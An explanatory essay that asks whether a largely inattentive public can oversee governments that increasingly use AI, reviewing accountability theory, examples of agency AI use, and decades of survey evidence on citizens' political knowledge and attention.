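# Can an inattentive public oversee a government that runs on AI?

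## What it means for a public to oversee a government that uses AI

Democracy rests on the idea that citizens can find out what their government does and hold it accountable for what it does badly. Citizens do a little of this themselves when they complain, sue, protest or vote, but they leave most of it to reporters, auditors, legislators and judges. Survey researchers have found since the 1950s that most citizens follow public affairs only loosely. Scholars have argued ever since about how much that matters, and the spread of artificial intelligence through government gives them a new reason to do so.

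Of the 36 OECD members with data (mostly wealthy democracies), 35 use AI in at least one area of government, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). The United States did not take part in that survey, but its federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, according to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). The agencies labelled 445 of these "high-impact", meaning they affect people's rights or safety. Much of the rest is office work. Among OECD governments, the most common use of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) is helping staff draft documents and look up information.

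The market corrects some of the mistakes private firms make. A company that replaces its staff with bad software loses sales, as the economist Ben Zipperer pointed out at a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). A public agency that does the same keeps its clients, because people can't take a disability claim to a competing agency, so any correction has to come through oversight.

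### From a problem to its correction

Oversight is a chain of four steps. Someone detects a problem, and someone traces it to the body responsible. Enough people or institutions pay attention that the body cannot just wait for interest to fade. Then someone with the power to act corrects the problem or punishes whoever caused it.

Research on legal disputes suggests that oversight most often fails at its early steps. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps by which an injury becomes a legal dispute: naming, blaming and claiming. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Only when they came to see this as an illness (naming) could they hold an employer or manufacturer responsible (blaming) and ask for compensation (claiming). According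 to the paper, only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most drop out near the start. The paper is not about automated government, but the point applies there too. When a scoring system ranks a housing application too low, the applicant sees only a long wait, which people expect.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), discusses the difficulty of tracing who is responsible for a decision as the "problem of many hands". Many people contribute to a decision, committees change their members, and the people who wrote a rule have often left by the time it fails. When an AI system is involved, the fault may also lie with the vendor, the training data or whoever chose the thresholds. Courts and auditors often get around this problem by holding the whole organisation accountable, and parliaments by holding the minister accountable, whoever made the decision.

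Oversight by ordinary citizens depends heavily on traceability, the degree to which they can link an effect they feel to a government action and to the person responsible. Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* compares two American New Deal job programmes from the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid people directly, while the Public Works Administration subsidised jobs in private firms. The direct programme raised support for the Democrats, who had enacted it, but the subsidised one had no discernible effect on votes. This is evidence about gratitude for a job, though, and anger over a harm may affect votes differently.

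Accountability in the strict sense begins with the last two steps, attention and correction. Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an official or agency has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official or agency may face consequences. On this definition, a government that only publishes information has not yet accounted to anyone, since nobody has to read it. The body that finds a fault may also not be the one that fixes it. Ombudsmen and audit offices can expose mismanagement but usually cannot enforce a remedy, so they rely on parliament to press the minister.

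These steps need very different numbers of people. Suppose a faulty system wrongly cuts the benefits of 3,000 households in a state with four million voters. One claimant with a calculator can detect the error, and one lawyer or reporter may be able to trace it. But if two adults in every affected household vote against the governor over it, that is 6,000 votes, or 0.15% of the electorate, which matters only in a near tie. For an election to punish the error, a great many people it didn't affect have to hear about it and care. The political scientists Healy and Malhotra, as summarised by Moffett, divide this kind of backward-looking voting into observing, evaluating, attributing and voting, and voters can drop out at each stage.

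A court or a minister can correct a government error without any uninvolved voter knowing, so public ignorance does not by itself prove that oversight fails. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) builds on this idea in its classic defence of "fire-alarm oversight", in which legislators wait for affected people and groups to complain instead of monitoring the bureaucracy themselves. Below, "intermediary" means a body that watches government on the public's behalf, such as the press, an audit office, a legislature or a court.

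### AI that assists, recommends or decides

AI-mediated government means government in which AI systems draft, recommend, screen or decide in the exercise of state functions. It comes in degrees.

At the lowest level of use, AI assists a human worker. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI ethics in the British public sector, described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment, but the summary described something completely different. She caught the error because she had read the summary. Otherwise, the participant said, the person in her care might not have received the right care plan.

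AI has a larger role when it makes recommendations. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a machine-learning system that combines administrative data into a predictive risk score to help child-welfare staff screen cases. In some places AI also makes decisions, as in Los Angeles and New York, where systems adjust traffic signals as conditions change without anyone approving each adjustment. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) gives both examples.

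Staffing affects whether an AI tool only recommends or in effect decides. At a Washington conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the resources, as Will reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026). Rojas would let the tools do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans in the loop at the same event. If a caseworker's time for each recommendation falls from ten minutes to ten seconds, the decision passes from the caseworker to the software, even without an announced change of policy.

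Santoro doubts that a final human check preserves accountability, even when the reviewer is careful, because someone has already chosen the objective, the data and the trade-offs, and the reviewer may not see those choices. Santoro calls the belief that such a check is enough the "oversight fallacy". Froude (2026), in the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, accuses the US Department of Homeland Security of exploiting this fallacy by avoiding classifying tools as high-risk on the ground that a human reviews their output. If Froude is right, outsiders learn little from official assurances that AI only advises.

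Sometimes even the government employer does not know that its staff use AI. *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report to which the French social affairs inspectorate (IGAS) contributed, cites a September 2025 study by an association of senior local government managers. The study found that 40% of local authority staff use AI tools without permission.

### Substitution and misconduct

People who worry about AI in government tend not to distinguish between machines taking over officials' work and somebody abusing power. The two need separate names because either can happen without the other.

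AI substitution means that an AI system does work in a state function that an official used to do, whether or not the result is worse. Misconduct means unlawful, deceptive or abusive conduct in a state function, either by officials using automated systems or by a system acting outside its instructions.

Korea offers an example of substitution without any hint of misconduct. Its officials use an AI system to draft requests for proposals, the documents that invite firms to bid for public contracts, and the OECD reports that preparation time has fallen by 70%. Iceland's government chatbot, Askur, handles 90% of the questions citizens send in. American agencies use language software to sort the thousands of public comments that a proposed rule can attract. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled at the panel that Government Executive had reported on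 contractors who photocopied the comments, clipped them out and sorted the pieces by category. Contractors rather than officials did that work, so the case stretches the definition a little, but it shows how dull most substitution is. The US Transportation Department's plan to have AI draft regulations reaches much further into officials' own work.

Alleged misconduct is just as easy to find where AI has not replaced an official. Froude describes immigration agents who photograph protesters and observers without their permission, using an app that Homeland Security says can help identify them. If that is an abuse, the agents commit it. The app has not taken over anyone's job, but it helps an agent identify people in a crowd, which few agents could have done before.

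The two can also occur together. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had ChatGPT judge whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. Each answer had to be under 120 characters. Outsiders learned of this only because of a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients, is another example.

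Some harms fit neither word. The social worker's bad summary was an honest error. Santoro imagines a city whose management software, working as designed, steers repairs and investment towards neighbourhoods that already do well. No one has broken a rule, and no single decision looks wrong. A resident of a neighbourhood that loses out could be right that the city has treated it unfairly and still have no one to blame.

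### The argument

With these distinctions in place, a pessimistic argument about public oversight can be put quite tightly:

1. Most citizens know little about government and follow it loosely.
2. What they notice is mainly harm that is visible, personal and publicised.
3. AI substitution gives few such signals, and misconduct gives them only sometimes.
4. So oversight falls to intermediaries.
5. The intermediaries are weak, or depend on public attention themselves.

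If all five premises hold, AI could take over much of government, or go wrong inside it, long before anyone able to stop it had a reason to try. Premise 4 is meant to follow from the first three. Premise 5 contains two separate claims, and the problems they describe would need different remedies. An audit office with too few staff is weak even if the public is interested, whereas a newspaper that covers what its readers click on will neglect what they ignore.

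Every premise has critics, or at least people who think it proves less than it seems to. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*, strongly accepts the first premise, that voters lack the time, resources and motivation to gather the information they would need. He also gives the standard reply that people use shortcuts such as party labels and endorsements, and that, as Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in 1992, individual mistakes tend to cancel out across a large electorate. Ross thinks inequality and partisan hostility have weakened these defences. Arthur Lupia, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, objects to the question itself. According to a Russell Sage Foundation interview, he argues that what matters is what voters need to know, and that it is far from obvious they need to know the name of the Chief Justice.

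That interview also bears on premise 2. Scholars of retrospective voting, in which people judge a government by its results, hold that voters need only assess how the country is doing and then reward or punish whoever is in office. This requires neither personal injury nor scandal. The asbestos workers suggest that even personal injury may not be enough for people to hold a government to account, since their grave harm went unnamed for years. The idea that voters respond to effects whose cause they can trace is prominent but has had little empirical testing, according to *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint that aims to test it.

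In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders come close to stating premise 3 when they write that AI has entered all three branches of American government "largely without our notice or consent". Few countries have the official channels that might make up for this. Of the 36 OECD countries, 6 keep an open register of the algorithms they use, and 8 have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about government AI. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that governments are more willing to set expectations for everyone else's AI than to submit their own to equivalent scrutiny.

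Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, is the most direct opponent here. He argues that human agencies were already opaque because outsiders struggle to follow expert decisions, and that legally required procedures made them more so. He cites a revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles that took three years to change one number and drew 700,000 comments. He thinks AI could translate the technical material, bring out the assumptions behind a decision and let courts, Congress and the public question a huge record with little effort. This would need new law, he says, including a required dossier on every system that documents its purpose, testing and versions. His claim is about what AI could do if governments deploy it well, so it is compatible with a pessimistic view of how they use it now.

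Ross disputes premise 4. He argues that language models, properly regulated, could tell voters how a politician's choices affect their own lives, which would let them hold officials to account directly. His fallback for citizens who never ask still depends on intermediaries, since it holds that officials might behave better for fear that challengers, the media or opinion leaders would use the information against them.

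Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* contends that scholars have underrated congressional hearings, which have a sizeable effect on what agencies do, even though he thinks Congress is poorly designed for oversight. Caputo would add that overseers can use AI too. Brazil's Alice system already scans public purchasing for signs of fraud and error. In 2023 it reviewed nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits, on contracts worth about €4 billion. The OECD reports that Alice cut the time to process an audit from 400 days to 8.

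## What surveys show people know about their government

Premise 1 is that most citizens know little about government and follow it loosely. These are separate claims, since a person can watch the news every night and retain little of it. Political knowledge means correct factual beliefs about institutions, officeholders and policies, as measured by survey questions. This definition leaves out a lot of what people know about government, so a claimant who understands exactly how her benefits office works but doesn't know which party controls the Senate gets a low score.

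### How voters reasoned in the 1950s

Commentators explained Dwight Eisenhower's victory in the 1952 US presidential election as a swing towards conservatism. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse doubted that most voters thought in those terms. Interviewers had asked a national sample to judge the parties and candidates in their own words, and Converse sorted the respondents by the kind of reasoning they used.

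| Level | What the person's answers relied on | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologues | An abstract yardstick, nearly always liberal against conservative | 2.5% |
| Near-ideologues | The same yardstick, mentioned in passing or half understood | 9% |
| Group interest | How a party treats farmers, workers, business or black Americans | 42% |
| Nature of the times | War or peace, boom or slump, or one policy such as Social Security | 24% |
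| No issue content | Loyalty to a party whose aims the person could not describe, or a candidate's personality | 22.5% |

Fewer than one person in eight used the liberal-conservative scale that commentators took for granted. Democrats in the bottom two groups were much more likely to vote for Eisenhower than Democrats in the higher groups, so the people who changed the government were the least likely to have changed their ideology.

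Converse describes a man who called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich. When asked, he said he felt strongly that Washington should leave electric power and housing to private business. He knew whose side he was on, but nobody had told him which policies followed from that.

Americans may reason more ideologically now. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, returned to Converse's levels of conceptualization and found that well-developed belief systems have become more common since 2000, a period of intense conflict between politicians. This is evidence that people know more about what the parties stand for, but weaker evidence that they know what the government is doing.

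Converse also had a survey that asked the same people the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews. Ten in twenty would have done so if everyone had answered by flipping a coin. He estimated from congressional voting that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

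If people had been slowly changing their minds, their second answers would have predicted their third better than their first answers did. Instead, the first and second answers predicted the third equally well. To explain this, Converse proposed that part of the public held fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. He tested this on the question about private business, power and housing, where he expected it to fit best, and the data matched it almost perfectly.

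Suppose a share *s* of people have fixed opinions on the typical question and the rest answer at random, with even odds. Half of the rest would repeat their earlier answer by luck, so the total share who repeat it is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting that equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.3. Roughly three people in ten would have a real opinion, and the other seven would be making one up for the interviewer. This figure is rough, because the other questions fitted the model less well and Converse thought a small group did genuinely change their minds.

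Badly written questions could also make answers unstable. To check this, Converse looked at people who had raised a subject without prompting and examined their answers on that subject alone. Those answers were much more stable, nearly as stable as party loyalty, which hardly changed. Political scientists use the term "issue public" for the minority who follow a particular issue closely because it matters to them. For oversight, this is the most hopeful part of Converse's work, because a public that is vague about almost everything can still include people who know a great deal about, say, disability benefits.

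### Fifty years of quiz questions

Converse studied how people reason, while Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter measured how many facts people know. For their 1996 book *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters*, they collected more than 2,000 factual questions that pollsters had asked Americans over about fifty years. The questions covered institutions, such as how a bill becomes a law, as well as social conditions, current issues and public figures.

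*An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005) reports that only four in ten survey questions were answered correctly by more than half of those asked, and one in four by fewer than a quarter. Most people could say what a veto is and knew of the right to a jury trial. Most could not define "liberal" or "conservative", give the unemployment rate or say how much of the budget goes on defence. During the 1992 campaign, 86% of likely voters knew that the Bush family's dog was called Millie, but 15% knew that both candidates favoured the death penalty.

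Delli Carpini calls the average American poorly informed but not uninformed. The average score on a 50-question quiz was about half, but the best-informed 30% got more than seven in ten questions right and the worst-informed 30% got one in four.

Little of this changed between 1945 and 1989. In 1945, 43% of Americans could name neither of their US senators, and in 1989 the figure was 45%. In 1989 Delli Carpini and Keeter also repeated 14 questions that Gallup had first asked between 1945 and 1957. Scores rose by 4 to 15 points on eight of them, barely moved on three and fell by 5 to 10 points on the other three. But Americans had far more schooling by then, and when Delli Carpini and Keeter compared people with similar education, they found that knowledge had declined on most of the questions.

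Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993) complained that political scientists had so thoroughly accepted the public's ignorance that the main academic election survey asked very few knowledge questions between 1964 and 1980. Later evidence also points to public ignorance. When the Pew Research Center repeated some 1989 questions in 2007, the share of people who could name the vice president had slipped from 74% to 69%, but Pew saw little change across the whole set, a conclusion that Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fourth of July* endorses. Decades of new schools, television channels and websites made facts about government much easier to get without making them much more widely known. Governments that publish more about their AI systems should probably not expect public knowledge to grow in proportion.

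The people who know most are older, richer, white and male. On the 1989 quiz, older white men with family incomes above $50,000 got 65% right, more than two and a half times the score of younger black women with family incomes under $20,000. Three quarters of black respondents scored below three quarters of white respondents. The gaps by race, sex and class had hardly changed in forty years. This is awkward for oversight, because poor households deal most with benefits offices and are among those least likely to know how the wider system works.

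Other countries often do better, though not on everything. Newsweek's *How Dumb Are We* (2011) cites a 2009 study in which 76% of Finns, 75% of Britons and 68% of Danes could identify the Taliban, compared with 58% of Americans, even though the United States was leading the war against them. In a comparison Delli Carpini reports, Americans averaged fewer than three correct answers out of ten about their own legislature, Britons more than six out of ten, and Canadians 9.8 out of eleven. The questions differed between countries, so the exact gaps mean little, but they are too large for wording alone to explain. National circumstances seem to matter, so the American figures are a poor guide to what other democracies can expect.

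### The three branches, 2006 to 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania regularly asks Americans to name the three branches of their government. The telephone figures below come from its *2022 Constitution Day Survey* (2022), and the online figures come from its later publications.

| Year | Named all three, by telephone | Named all three, online |
|---|---|---|
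| 2006 | 33% | |
| 2011 | 38% | |
| 2013 | 38% | |
| 2014 | 36% | |
| 2015 | 31% | |
| 2016 | 26% | |
| 2017 | 26% | |
| 2018 | 32% | |
| 2019 | 39% | |
| 2020 | 51% | |
| 2021 | 56% | |
| 2022 | 47% | 72% |
| 2023 | | 66% |
| 2024 | | 65% |
| 2025 | | 70% |
| 2026 | | 65% |

The phone and online results in the table have to be read as separate series. In August 2022 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the question both by phone and online, and the online group did better by 25 points. Online respondents can look up answers. The centre's *Mode Effects in Online Knowledge Surveys* (2023) describes an experiment to see how many did. Researchers asked a random half of about 1,000 online respondents to promise not to use outside sources. In that half, 63% named all three branches, against 72% of the others. When asked the year of *Geer v. Connecticut*, an obscure Supreme Court case about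 transporting wild birds between states, 3% of those asked to promise got it right, against 8% of the others.

The yearly survey has asked for the promise since 2023, and the gap has narrowed but not closed. Part of the remaining gap may arise because people who join online panels use the internet more and are more partisan, and part because no interviewer is waiting for an answer. The telephone survey had a weakness too, since only about 3% of the people called took part. The true figure could be closer to half or closer to two thirds.

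The Annenberg Public Policy Center thinks people learn about government when it is in the news. Its *Americans’ Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (2022) links the high scores of 2020 and 2021 to a pandemic, two impeachment inquiries, a presidential election and the attack on the Capitol. Its *Americans’ Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2025) gives a similar explanation for 2018 and 2025, when a new Trump administration issued many orders and the courts and Congress responded.

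The timing fits fairly well, but 2016 was also a presidential election year, and it tied for the lowest score in the series. Some results also change too much in a year to be explained by people learning and forgetting. Between 2021 and 2022, the share who could name freedom of religion as a First Amendment right fell from 56% to 24%. Over the same period, the share who wrongly placed the right to bear arms in the First Amendment tripled to 9%. The 2022 survey came a few weeks after the Supreme Court and Congress had both acted on guns. News seems to make some answers easier to recall for a while, including wrong ones.

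The 2026 result is consistent with that. *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that the share who could name all three fell from 70% to 65%, a change that was not statistically significant. But the share naming freedom of speech fell significantly, from 79% to 73%, returning to its 2024 level.

The evidence of lasting learning is better for what people know about the parties. In 1960, about a fifth of Americans thought the Democrats were the more liberal party on federal aid to minorities, and about a fifth named the Republicans. By 1968, after the parties had moved apart on civil rights, 50% to 60% named the Democrats and only about a tenth the Republicans. Converse noticed something similar in the 1960 election, when almost everyone quickly learned that the Democratic candidate was Catholic. He thought this news spread because it was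 so simple, and that more complicated information about why one thing goes with another would not have spread the same way.

### Do the quizzes make people look worse than they are?

Critics of this research have good evidence that it exaggerates public ignorance. The Wilson Quarterly's *America's Ignorant Voters* repeats a typical finding, that in 1996 only 10% of American adults could identify William Rehnquist as chief justice. The political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira examined how the American National Election Study, the main academic survey of US voters, had marked answers to that sort of question. It had counted people as wrong if they called Rehnquist a Supreme Court justice without saying "chief". When Gibson and Caldeira gave people answers to choose from, they found far more knowledge of the court.

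Annenberg's surveys support them. In 2022, only 24% could name freedom of religion unprompted, but 76% could pick from three statements the correct one, that Congress cannot establish an official religion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *A Majority of Americans Can't Recall Most First Amendment Rights* (2024) reports that 86% knew in 2024 that Supreme Court justices are appointed, not elected. Guessing inflates such scores. If everyone who didn't know had flipped a coin, an 86% score would mean that 72% knew. Even then, these questions suggest far more knowledge than the naming questions do.

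Low scores also partly reflect indifference to the quiz. In a survey experiment with more than 1,200 Americans, Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia offered some people a dollar for each correct answer, gave others a day to answer instead of a minute, and gave a third group both. The number of correct answers rose by between 11% and 24%. These are proportional gains, so someone who would have got five questions right out of fourteen might get six. Even with money and extra time, poorly informed people did not become well-informed.

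Lupia objects more broadly that the surveys test quick recall and not the ability to find things out when a decision calls for it. This seems right about many decisions. A voter who can't name her senator can look him up when she wants to write to him. Being able to look things up helps less with oversight, because people who don't know that an agency has changed its methods have no reason to search for what changed.

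Delli Carpini also argues that voters can use shortcuts such as party labels and endorsements sensibly only if they know enough to tell whether the party or endorser shares their interests. He adds that better-informed people hold steadier opinions, vote more consistently with them, and differ in their views from less informed people in similar circumstances. For example, among people on low incomes, the better informed are more supportive of government job programmes. This evidence is correlational, and people who care about politics both learn more and think harder about their vote, so some of the difference may come from interest rather than knowledge.

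### When errors cancel and when they add up

Page and Shapiro accept that most people know little, but argue that this doesn't matter much because people's mistakes cancel out. Their argument works very well under the right conditions.

Suppose 100,000 people vote between two candidates, one of whom would clearly govern better. Ten per cent of the voters are informed and all choose the better candidate, while the other 90,000 guess at random. About 45,000 of the guessers pick each side, so the better candidate wins by roughly 55,000 to 45,000. The number of guessers who pick the better candidate will typically differ from 45,000 by about 150. That candidate loses only if the number falls more than 5,000 short, so the electorate makes the right choice virtually every time, even though nine in ten voters know nothing.

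If the 90,000 uninformed voters share a mistake, perhaps because they all saw the same misleading advertisement, and they all vote accordingly, the better candidate loses by 90,000 to 10,000. A much weaker lean is enough to change the result. If a share *i* of voters is informed and each of the others picks the better candidate with probability *q*, the better candidate can be expected to win only when *i* + (1 − *i*)*q* is more than one half. With *i* at 10%, *q* has to be above 44.4%, so the worse candidate wins if the uninformed split 56 to 44 in his favour.

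Errors often lean one way, so they don't cancel out across respondents. Late in 1996, after the US budget deficit had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion in four years, the American National Election Study asked whether it had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Although the president was a Democrat, only 39% of Democrats said it had gone down, and far fewer Republicans did. Some Republicans may have known the answer and preferred not to give a Democratic president the credit, but wrong answers given for that reason don't cancel out either.

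Delli Carpini raises an objection that applies even when the guesses are perfectly random. In the first election above, the informed 10% decide the outcome because the other votes cancel out. This serves the public only if the informed voters want what the rest would want if they knew more. The 1989 quiz suggests that the informed voters would be disproportionately prosperous white men. Where their interests differ from those of, say, people who rely on housing assistance, the prosperous would decide the outcome.

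### Choosing a party and noticing a change

Most of this dispute is about elections, where the defenders of the public have a decent case. Voters can use shortcuts to work out roughly which side each party is on, and even the quarter of Converse's sample who judged parties by war, peace and prosperity could roughly assess a government's results.

Noticing a change in how an agency works takes different knowledge. Suppose a housing office starts using a model to score applications instead of having caseworkers assess them. To spot this from outside, a person would have to know how the office used to decide, notice that its decisions have changed, and connect the change to a new method when a staff shortage or a hard winter would explain it just as well. Party labels don't help with this, particularly if neither party has mentioned the subject.

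A large electorate also has little knowledge to average. If only ten of the 100,000 voters know about the housing office and the rest vote on other things, or at random, the side those ten favour would win only about 51% of the time.

Quiz scores are therefore a weak guide to whether people could notice such a change. The examples Delli Carpini gives from his 2,000 questions concern laws, rights, social conditions and politicians, and none is about how an agency reaches a decision. An applicant for housing assistance who cannot name one branch of government may know how many weeks the office used to take to reply, which a constitutional lawyer who has never applied would not know.

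The knowledge these quizzes measure becomes more useful once someone has noticed a problem and wants to do something about it, because it helps to know who is responsible. In 2024, 23% of Americans thought that Congress has the final say on whether a president's action is constitutional, and only a little over half knew which party controlled each chamber. Delli Carpini describes a week in 1991 when members of the New York State Senate received dozens of calls from constituents telling them how to vote on Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court. The callers had followed the news and formed a view, but it is the United States Senate that votes on Supreme Court nominations.

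## What the public does notice, and what draws its attention

The second claim in Premise 1 is that most citizens follow government loosely. Political attention is how closely and how often a person follows public affairs.

Americans pay less attention to the news than they did a decade ago. *Americans are following the news less closely than they used to* (Forman-Katz, 2025) compares Pew Research Center surveys that asked how closely people follow the news. These are the shares who answered "all or most of the time".

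| Group | 2016 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 51% | 36% |
| Under 30 | 27% | 15% |
| 65 and older | 75% | 62% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 57% | 36% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 49% | 39% |

Most of the others still follow the news a little. In 2025, 38% of adults said they followed it some of the time, 18% only now and then, and 7% hardly ever. The starting figure may have been higher because 2016 was an election year. Some people probably also exaggerate how closely they follow the news, since *Americans' Complicated Relationship With News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) found that 80% think Americans have a duty to be informed when they vote.

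Many people now expect the news to reach them without any effort. "News finds you nowadays," a man in his forties told a focus group. In that December 2025 survey, 49% said they mostly get news because they happen to come across it, up from 39% when Pew Research Center asked in 2019. The figure was 73% among adults under 30, while 73% of those 65 and older said they mostly look for news. Nearly half of all adults (47%) thought they could stay informed without actively following the news.

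Most people (64%) say they mostly come across opinions on an issue or event, while 21% say they mostly seek them out. People are more likely to seek out up-to-date or in-depth information than to come across it. So someone who waits for the news will often see opinions about a story before the story itself, and may never learn the details. About half (52%) are worn out by the amount of news, and 48% say most of what they come across has nothing to do with their lives.

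Premise 1 therefore looks right about attention, at least for the United States. But a public that pays little attention overall can still pay attention at the right moment, and political scientists have proposed several ways this could happen.

### Waiting for an alarm

The historian and sociologist Michael Schudson compared citizens to parents watching small children at a swimming pool. The parents look idle, but they will jump up if a child gets into trouble. In *The Good Citizen* (1998) he called this kind of citizen "monitorial", meaning one who scans for signs of trouble instead of following politics continuously.

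In *A New Standard of News Quality*, Zaller (2003) asked what kind of news an inattentive citizen needs. Journalists and scholars usually hold that the news should give everyone enough to form opinions on all the major issues. Zaller thinks this asks too much of people, and that the extra detail would go mostly to people whose votes it won't change, because well-informed voters tend to stay with their party whatever happens. In surveys about the Watergate and Lewinsky scandals, better-informed Democrats and Republicans differed more in how harshly they judged the president than less-informed ones did. The least informed voters account for much of the swing from one election to the next.

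He proposed a "burglar alarm" standard instead. Most of the time, reporters don't need to demand the public's attention. When something important happens, they should cover it intensely and dramatically, with the parties and interest groups debating it, until hardly anyone can miss it. He adapted the idea from McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarm", but changed the metaphor because a fire alarm mainly alerts officials and he wanted one that would alert the public.

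Zaller's example is US House elections, where activists and interest groups study each member's record. If they find a weakness, a strong challenger runs, and local newspapers cover the race so heavily that even uninterested voters hear about it. Members who know this can happen avoid doing things that voters would dislike if they found out.

Zaller used data on local newspapers collected by the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold. Of the 22 members of Congress in the sample who sought re-election, five lost or came close to losing, and the papers ran an average of 81 articles on each of those campaigns. They ran about 18 on each of the other 17. Zaller's assistant also looked up House Ethics Committee rulings on members since 1990, and the local paper had covered all nine. But the papers rarely or only intermittently covered committee work, where members do most of their questioning of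 agencies.

*The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* (Bennett, 2003) replied that Americans already have this kind of news, and that the alarm rings too often. In the early 1990s murder rates were falling and other serious crime was flat, but television showed more and more violent crime. Politicians took up the subject, and states passed "three strikes" laws that sent large numbers of people to prison, some for fairly minor offences.

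False alarms also use up attention that could go to real ones. Suppose the press raises 50 alarms in a year, 10 of them about real failures, and a citizen who can't tell them apart has the patience to look into five. Her chance of looking into any given failure is one in ten. Without the 40 false alarms, it would be one in two.

Bennett's other objection, which matters more for oversight, is that Zaller's standard does not account for real problems that set off no alarm. Reporters raise alarms most readily when officials are already fighting in public, and they tend to pass over problems that are too complicated to explain or too expensive to investigate. Bennett points out that Zaller's own research supports the link between news coverage and conflict among officials. If no official has a reason to complain about a faulty system, a monitorial citizen can scan the headlines for years without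 learning of the fault.

### People who follow one subject

The public can also divide up the work of watching the government, because different controversies interest different people. Converse found that minorities of the public, known as issue publics, had stable opinions on the subjects they cared about. If 1% of a state's four million voters follow housing policy, that is 40,000 people, far more than it takes to fill a hearing or find a lawyer.

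The rest of the public can then rely on what these people know. The economist Anthony Downs called this subsidised information, because a union, a charity or a party has already paid to produce it. Zaller cites a study by Lupia of five complicated measures on the same California ballot. Voters who knew only which groups supported or opposed each measure sorted the measures out nearly as well as voters who knew the details.

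This is good evidence that a few informed people can guide many others once a question is on the ballot, but weaker evidence that they would notice a question nobody has raised yet. Issue publics form around subjects people already recognise, such as rents, guns or disability benefits, and how an office sorts its files is seldom one of them.

Some issue publics also have trouble keeping their members. A gun owner may care about gun laws for fifty years, but a housing applicant has a strong reason to stop following housing policy once she gets a home. The people with the most recent experience of an agency often stop paying attention to it when their own case ends, and what they noticed is lost unless an organisation has written it down.

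### The public as a thermostat

Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995 that the public behaves like a thermostat. It doesn't know the exact temperature, but it can tell whether it wants more heat or less. Pollsters rarely ask people how much the government should spend on schools. They ask whether it should spend more, less or about the same, and the answer depends on two things:

relative preference = preferred policy − actual policy

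Suppose three voters want their state to spend $80, $100 and $130 per resident on child protection, and it spends $90. Their relative preferences, meaning what they want minus what the state spends, are −$10, +$10 and +$40, so two of the three tell a pollster they want more. If the legislature raises spending to $110, their relative preferences become −$30, −$10 and +$20, and only one wants more. Politicians who read the poll see a swing against spending and know they can stop raising it, although no voter has changed their mind about how much the state should spend.

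Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* compares government budgets with opinion polls over time, across nineteen policy areas in the United States, Britain and Canada. It finds strong evidence that demand for more spending falls as spending rises, and that politicians respond to the change in demand. The response was stronger in some areas than in others, partly because the public cares more about some of them. The public's response was not confined to people who follow politics closely, which makes this the best evidence that an inattentive public can keep track of government.

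It can do so only if people get a signal that policy has changed. If nobody hears that the state now spends $110, the voters still compare their wishes with $90, and two of the three still ask for more. Soroka and Wlezien said on a Niskanen Center podcast that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good idea of which way national policy is heading. According to slides on their work published by the World Association for Public Opinion Research (WAPOR, 2017), the information also has to be clear, and federalism affects how clear it is. When three levels of government pay for schools, it is harder to know whether spending on them has gone up.

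Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, doubt that the public follows spending even that closely. They think people know which party holds the White House and infer the rest. Their example is Barack Obama's health-care law. Its central feature came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the law resembled a plan Mitt Romney had put forward as Republican governor of Massachusetts. People still saw it as decisively liberal because a Democratic president proposed it and Democrats passed it.

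Coggins and colleagues show that this shortcut is enough to produce the swings in the polls. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, policy might sit at 30 under Democratic governments and 70 under Republican ones, with a third of the public to the left of both parties, a third between them and a third to the right of both. Under a Democratic president, only the left-hand group (33%) wants government to do more. Under a Republican, the middle group does too, which brings the total to 67%. Opinion therefore swings with the presidency even if nobody looks at a budget.

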